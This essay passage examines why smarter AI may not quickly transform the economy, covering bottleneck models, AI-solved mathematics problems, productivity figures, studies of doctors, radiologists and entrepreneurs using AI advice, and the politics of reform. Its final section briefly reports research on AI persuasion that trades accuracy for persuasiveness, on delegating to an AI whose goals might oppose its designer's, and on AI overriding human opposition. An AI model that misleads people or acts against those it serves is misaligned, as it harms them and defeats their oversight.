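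Intelligence can also make scarce inputs go further. Suppose one drug candidate in ten passes its clinical trials. If a better designer raises that to two in ten, the same number of trials produces twice as many drugs. This is a much bigger gain than saving time on design, but it also has a limit, because the success rate can't exceed 100%.

The estimates may also fail far from present conditions. In AI research, by rough estimates, the computing power available for experiments has grown about a hundred-million-fold since the early 2010s, while researchers' combined effort has grown at most about ten-thousand-fold. If both mattered at the start and the harmonic formula had applied ever since, extra computing power would add almost nothing by now, yet AI companies still compete to buy it. A defender of the formula can reasonably answer that the relevant input is the number of experiments close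 in size to the largest models, which has changed much less because those models have grown so much. But then the size of the bottleneck depends on how the economist chooses to measure the inputs.

AI's advantages in copying and handling data don't depend on how clever each system is. Copying doesn't raise Jones's ceiling, because a thousand copies working in parallel count the same as one machine a thousand times as productive, and the ceiling already assumes infinite productivity. But copying could let AI approach the ceiling without becoming much smarter than people.

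Handling data might raise the ceiling itself. If software learned from thousands of sensors how to get 10 percent more glass out of the same furnaces, physical output and the ceiling in Kording and Marinescu's formula would both rise by 10 percent. Building more furnaces would also raise the ceiling. Their ceiling applies only while physical output is fixed, and a richer economy can invest in increasing that output.

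### Mathematics in 2026

A mathematician can check a proof without a laboratory, and a computer can often check it faster. Jones therefore expected that superintelligence could speed up pure mathematics enormously, since nearly all the work is cognitive, but might speed up drug development or particle physics only modestly. The prediction about mathematics has held up well.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, reports that AI systems, or people with heavy help from them, solved dozens of open problems in the few months before December 2026. In the middle of 2025, the headline news had been that AI matched the world's best high-school students at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, with the company's internal models.

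In Jones's model, with θ at −1 and machines starting at a third of spending, infinitely capable machines would have to take over about 79 percent of what mathematicians used to do for mathematics to advance 50 times as fast as before. The model is only loosely comparable to actual mathematics, because it holds the budget fixed and AI companies have spent heavily on mathematical problems. Progress may also slow once AI models have solved the problems within their reach.

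Solutions to open mathematics problems have been cheap compared with the cost of a research career. In October, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the average computing cost very roughly at between $100 and $1,000 per result. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so it released no result for more than nine in ten of them. Thinking is therefore still scarce even in mathematics, and a more capable model would have many problems left to work on.

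Mathematicians also want to understand the solutions to their problems. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical uses for the October results, but had no doubt that some would follow if mathematicians understood the new ideas. If each of the 372 papers takes a specialist a month to absorb, the full set would take 31 years of specialists' time. Understanding the results could become the next bottleneck, unless people leave that to AI as well.

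### Productivity and experiments

The economy has changed less dramatically. Output per hour in American businesses outside farming rose by 2.1 percent between the third quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is close to the average since the late 1940s. In Britain, McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles report in *Q3 2026* that growth fell to 2.5 percent over the same year, from 4.1 percent the year before.

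The most recent American quarter looks stronger. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives an annual rate of 3.6 percent for business as a whole, or about 0.9 percent more output per hour in three months, and only 0.3 percent a year for manufacturing. A single quarter is too noisy to show that AI is speeding up office work while a lack of machinery holds back factories. American productivity has also grown consistently since the pandemic, according to Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026), so AI can't account for all of the growth.

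These figures fit the bottleneck models, but they also fit several other explanations. Pure mathematics is far too small a part of the economy to affect them. If AI had doubled the output of one worker in fifty, total output per hour would be only about 2 percent higher, and a gain of that size spread over a few years would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. Jones's model also concerns how fast researchers make discoveries, which affect productivity only after firms have built something with them. Slow growth in 2026 is good evidence that great intelligence does not transform an economy at once, but weak evidence about the next ten years.

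Laboratory sciences would be a better test, because researchers there use the same AI models as mathematicians but have to wait for experiments. The case for a bottleneck in these fields still rests on theoretical models and on older examples such as AlphaFold. Kording observes that new cures require trials on human volunteers, whose numbers grow slowly. Those trials usually take several years, so most drugs designed with the AI models of 2026 will not reach patients before the 2030s, and it is too early to judge from drug approvals how much those models have helped.

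## Do people and institutions act on better answers?

Even without a physical bottleneck, a correct answer has no effect until somebody acts on it. That person must ask the right question, understand the reply, trust it, want what it recommends and have the power to carry it out. Suppose an AI system is right 90 percent of the time, and each of these five steps succeeds 80 percent of the time, independently of the others. Only 29 percent of questions then lead to the right action. A flawless AI would raise that to 33 percent, while ensuring that everybody understood the original system's replies would raise it to 37 percent.

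### Asking the question and reading the reply

The clearest evidence on the first two steps comes from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). In this experiment, 1,298 British adults imagined having the symptoms in one or two of ten scenarios, such as a student's sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They named the conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose among five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used a chatbot running GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly search engines and health websites.

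| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Control group | a little under half | about the same as people using the models |

People with a chatbot therefore did worse than the control group at naming a condition, and no better at deciding what to do.

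People failed to benefit from much of what the models knew. When they described the symptoms in their own words, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73 percent of conversations. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that Bean and colleagues read closely, the person's first message left out information the model needed. People were also poor at telling which of the models' suggestions were right. The models suggested about two conditions per conversation, of which 34 percent were right, and 39 percent of the conditions people finally listed were right.

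Better AI could fix both problems. Like a good doctor, it could ask about symptoms that patients don't know matter, and it could say which of its suggestions is most likely and why. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the distance between a patient's story and a case ready for diagnosis the "preformulation gap", and objects that most tests of medical chatbots start with a case somebody has already prepared. But Bean and colleagues collected their data in late 2024, and they think it's unclear whether newer models' greater medical knowledge would help real users.

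Doctors know which details matter, so they should get more from a chatbot. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) now includes a 2026 experiment with a much stronger model, GPT-5.4. In it, 101 American generalists each wrote plans for six cases of the kind they might refer to a specialist. They did two without AI, two with GPT-5.4, and two with any tools they liked. Specialists had already rated thousands of possible actions for benefit and harm.

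The doctors' plans scored higher when they had access to AI, but still lower than plans written by leading models alone. Doctors who used GPT-5.4 averaged fewer than two exchanges with it per case and often left out its good suggestions. If they had adopted everything it suggested, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they actually wrote and the model's own.

Some of these omissions may have been deliberate, since much of what both doctors and models left out concerned counselling and follow-up, which a generalist may not see as part of the answer. Doctors also have reason to check a model's advice. Across 24 AI systems, the advice could have caused severe harm in up to a quarter of cases, usually because it left out something important.

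### Trusting a machine by the right amount

People do not always distrust a machine's advice, though distrust is the usual explanation when they ignore it. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes often preferred a human forecaster, even one they had seen do worse. The researchers called this algorithm aversion. But in 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that people gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm.

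Newer evidence also suggests that many people are willing to take advice from AI. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites a study in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after a 20-minute conversation. But it also cites a study in which people were less likely to adopt moral advice when the AI justified it badly.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that trust alone is not enough. They asked 227 radiologists to judge chest X-rays, sometimes with predictions from an AI image classifier. The classifier was trained on about 250,000 X-rays and was far narrower than a chatbot such as GPT-5.4. It was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists when measured against the combined opinion of five chest specialists.

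Seeing the predictions moved the radiologists' estimates 18 percent closer to the program's, but didn't make them more accurate on average. Only 16 percent of them thought the program inaccurate. Giving them the patient's clinical history, which the program lacked, reduced their average error by 4 percent.

Agarwal and colleagues trace the problem to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the program's prediction too little weight, though this mistake alone would still have left them better off than without the program. They also treated the prediction as independent of what they had seen themselves. Suppose a radiologist starts from even odds, notices a faint shadow and raises the odds of disease to 2 to 1. The program also gives odds of 2 to 1, based on the same shadow. If she counts this as new evidence, she doubles the odds again to 4 to 1, or 80 percent. They should stay at 2 to 1, or about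 67 percent, because the program has added no new information.

The predictions helped when the program was confident and did harm when it was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless training can correct these mistakes, most cases should go to either a radiologist or the program, not both. Another solution is a more capable AI that could also read the clinical history and combine the evidence itself.

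### Choosing which advice to follow

Business advice is harder to check than an X-ray reading. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) studied 640 small-business owners in Kenya. Some received a GPT-4 assistant on WhatsApp, and the others received business guides, which hardly anyone used.

The assistant had no detectable effect on average revenue and profit. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that owners who had been doing badly did nearly 10 percent worse because of it, while those who had been doing well may have gained over 15 percent.

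Both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but acted on different parts of it. The struggling owners were especially likely to follow generic suggestions to cut prices and advertise. The successful ones found changes that suited their business, such as another source of power during blackouts or a new detergent for a car wash. This explanation comes from an exploratory analysis of messages and surveys, so it is less certain than the overall result.

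A price cut could hurt a shopkeeper's profit. If she buys milk at 50 shillings a carton and sells it at 60, she earns 10 on each. If she lowers the price by 5 percent to 57, she earns 7 and must sell 43 percent more cartons to make the same profit. An assistant that knew her costs could have warned her of this.

Other firms don't know what to use AI for. *Mapping AI into Production* describes an experiment with 515 fast-growing start-ups, some of which learned how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. Those start-ups found 44 percent more uses for AI than the rest and had 1.9 times the revenue. The most successful firms gained the most. Both groups could use the same AI models, so the gain came from knowing where to apply them.

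### Refusing good advice, and needing permission to take it

Some people understand and trust an answer but don't want what it recommends. Suppose a daily pill would reduce a man's risk of a heart attack over the next ten years from 10 percent to 7.5 percent. He would have to take about 3,650 pills for a one-in-forty chance of avoiding a heart attack, and he dislikes taking pills. An AI adviser could check that he understands the figures and isn't worried about a side effect the pill doesn't have. It might also find a treatment he needs only twice a year. If he still says no, he has no misunderstanding that a better explanation could correct. A nudge, such as an automatic repeat prescription, might get him to take the pills, but it wouldn't show that he wanted them.

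Managers may also have their own reasons for not using AI. Buteau's *AI delegation is a management choice not a capability test* summarises a 2026 study by Innessa Colaiacovo and Rembrand Koning, which found that whether 199 start-up founders used AI depended as much on their willingness to hand over work as on how capable they thought it was. A founder who insists on answering customers herself may be underrating the AI, or may have started the company because she likes talking to customers.

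Patients who want to follow an AI's advice often need a doctor's agreement. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) offered a chatbot to a random half of the patients who had booked appointments with 117 doctors at a Chinese hospital. The chatbot ran on a widely used kind of language model adapted for health care. Patients used it before only 17 percent of the visits for which it was offered.

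Across all visits with access, the share that ended in a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points from 87 percent, and the share that included a diagnostic test rose by 2.7 points from 23 percent. If access affected only the 17 percent who used the chatbot, the prescription share among them fell by about 27 points (4.6 / 0.17). These changes occurred mainly among doctors who said they were open to patients' input, while doctors who insisted on their own authority prescribed much as before.

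It is not clear that the patients were better off. The chatbot attached a warning to 88 percent of its mentions of antibiotics, but recommended tests without reservation 94.5 percent of the time. Chen and colleagues link this pattern to developers' fear of legal liability, since a developer may be sued over a harmful drug but doesn't pay for an unnecessary test. Doctors who resisted the advice may have been stubborn, or they may have been protecting patients from the developers' priorities.

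### Why losers block reforms that raise the total

Before an institution can act, people with different interests must agree. Those who object may fully understand the proposal, like the water sellers in Fukuyama's example.

Suppose a government could replace the paperwork at its ports with a free online system. Traders would gain $100 million, but the customs brokers who now fill in the forms would lose $40 million. The brokers can stop the reform by going on strike, so the government promises to raise $50 million for them from the traders once the system is running.

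| Gain or loss, $ million | Traders | Brokers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reform | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reform, promise kept | +50 | +10 | +60 |
| Reform, promise broken | +100 | −40 | +60 |

Everyone prefers the second row to the first. The political Coase theorem, named after the economist Ronald Coase, builds on this idea. It holds that a society will adopt any policy that raises the total, because the winners can pay the losers to accept it. In 2003 the economist Daron Acemoglu explained that the theorem often fails because no outside court can reliably force a government to keep its promises, whereas a private buyer who breaks a contract can end up in court.

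Once the online system works, nobody needs the brokers and a strike is no longer a threat. The government can then please the traders by cancelling the payment. If the brokers believe the promise will hold with probability p, they expect

50p − 40

from the reform, so they will block it unless p is at least 0.8. Paying them first reverses the problem, because they could take the money and strike anyway. More intelligence on either side would not help, since the brokers have already predicted correctly what the government will be tempted to do.

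Better forecasts can help when people don't know whether they will gain or lose from a reform. In 1991 Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik showed how this uncertainty can defeat a reform that would benefit most people. Suppose 40 of 100 voters know that they will gain $1,000. Of the other 60, 20 will gain $1,000 and 40 will lose $1,000, but nobody knows who. Each of the 60 expects to lose $333 on average, so the reform fails by 60 votes to 40. If an AI could tell each voter what would happen to them, the reform would pass by 60 to 40. Such forecasts could also defeat a useful reform if the people it would hurt had expected to gain.

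People who profit from existing arrangements may slow whole economies by resisting change. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the American think tank EIG, discusses research by Teresa Fort and colleagues, who found that firms get at least as many ideas per research dollar as before. The research did not establish what else is slowing growth, but EIG suggests several candidates, including rent-seeking, in which firms use political influence to hold off competitors. It cites evidence that market leaders are more likely than other firms to have political connections and less likely to innovate.

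### Permission in stages

Even a change that nobody blocks may have to wait for a regulator's permission. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the AI tools American regulators have approved for clinical decisions usually support a doctor rather than act alone. Suppose a state let an AI prescribe acne creams from a short list without a doctor's visit. Supervision would loosen in stages: a doctor would approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review each decision afterwards for the next 400, and then check a weekly sample.

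A more intelligent model would not reach the second stage any sooner, because the rule is based on the number of patients. If ten people a week sign up, doctors will approve every prescription for ten weeks and review every decision for another 40. The delay does provide evidence about safety. If none of the first 100 patients comes to serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still plausibly be as high as 3 percent. If none of the first 500 does, the rate could plausibly be no higher than about 0.6 percent. An AI company could shorten the wait by recruiting patients faster, or by persuading the state that other evidence is good enough.

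### Could AI persuade, bargain or act for itself?

People who expect a great deal from AI can reply that persuasion and bargaining are cognitive skills too. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that short conversations with GPT-4 Turbo reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they had chosen by about 20 percent on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months. The model mostly offered facts and arguments, so a better explanation can correct this kind of error.

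The same skill can mislead people. In 2025 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people and found that methods that made the models more persuasive on political issues also tended to make them less accurate. An AI could persuade the customs brokers to trust a promise that the government then breaks.

An AI negotiator might instead make the promise more believable. It could divide the port reform into ten stages and arrange for a foreign bank to release $5 million to the brokers as each stage begins, so that neither side could gain much by cheating once. But the brokers' power to strike would shrink with every port that switched over, and a government could still tax the money back.

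The most direct way round human reluctance is to let the AI decide. For radiology, Agarwal and colleagues' results support this in many cases, because doctors and patients both want a correct diagnosis and doctors misuse the program's advice. The case for delegating is weaker if nobody is sure what the AI's goals are. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) analyses a designer who must decide how much to delegate to an AI that may share her goals or oppose them. If she has no information that limits how well or badly its choices could turn out, every improvement in the best case worsens the worst case by the same amount.

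Suppose a clinic has 50 doses of a drug for 100 patients, and the drug would help half of them. Giving out the doses at random helps 25 people on average. An AI that can tell who would benefit could help 50 if it shares the clinic's goal, or none if it opposes it. If the AI allocates only half of the doses, among half of the patients, and the rest are given out at random, the average is 37.5 if it shares the goal and 12.5 if it opposes it. Delegation raises the average if the AI is more likely to share the clinic's goal than to oppose it, but a cautious clinic may still refuse. Restricting an AI to a short list of mild treatments, like the acne creams, also limits the worst case.

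Fukuyama doubts that AI could overcome human opposition, Amodei thinks it should not try where people's rights are at stake, and Yudkowsky fears that it would succeed.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a danger that does not depend on AI being hostile. Governments and companies respond to people partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation, and AI could reduce that need. If AI did the brokers' paperwork before the negotiations began, a strike would not disrupt it, and the government could introduce the online system without compensating the brokers. The country as a whole would be $60 million better off, as it would be under the bargain, but the brokers would be $40 million worse off. The government could also impose a reform that cost the brokers more than everyone else gained.
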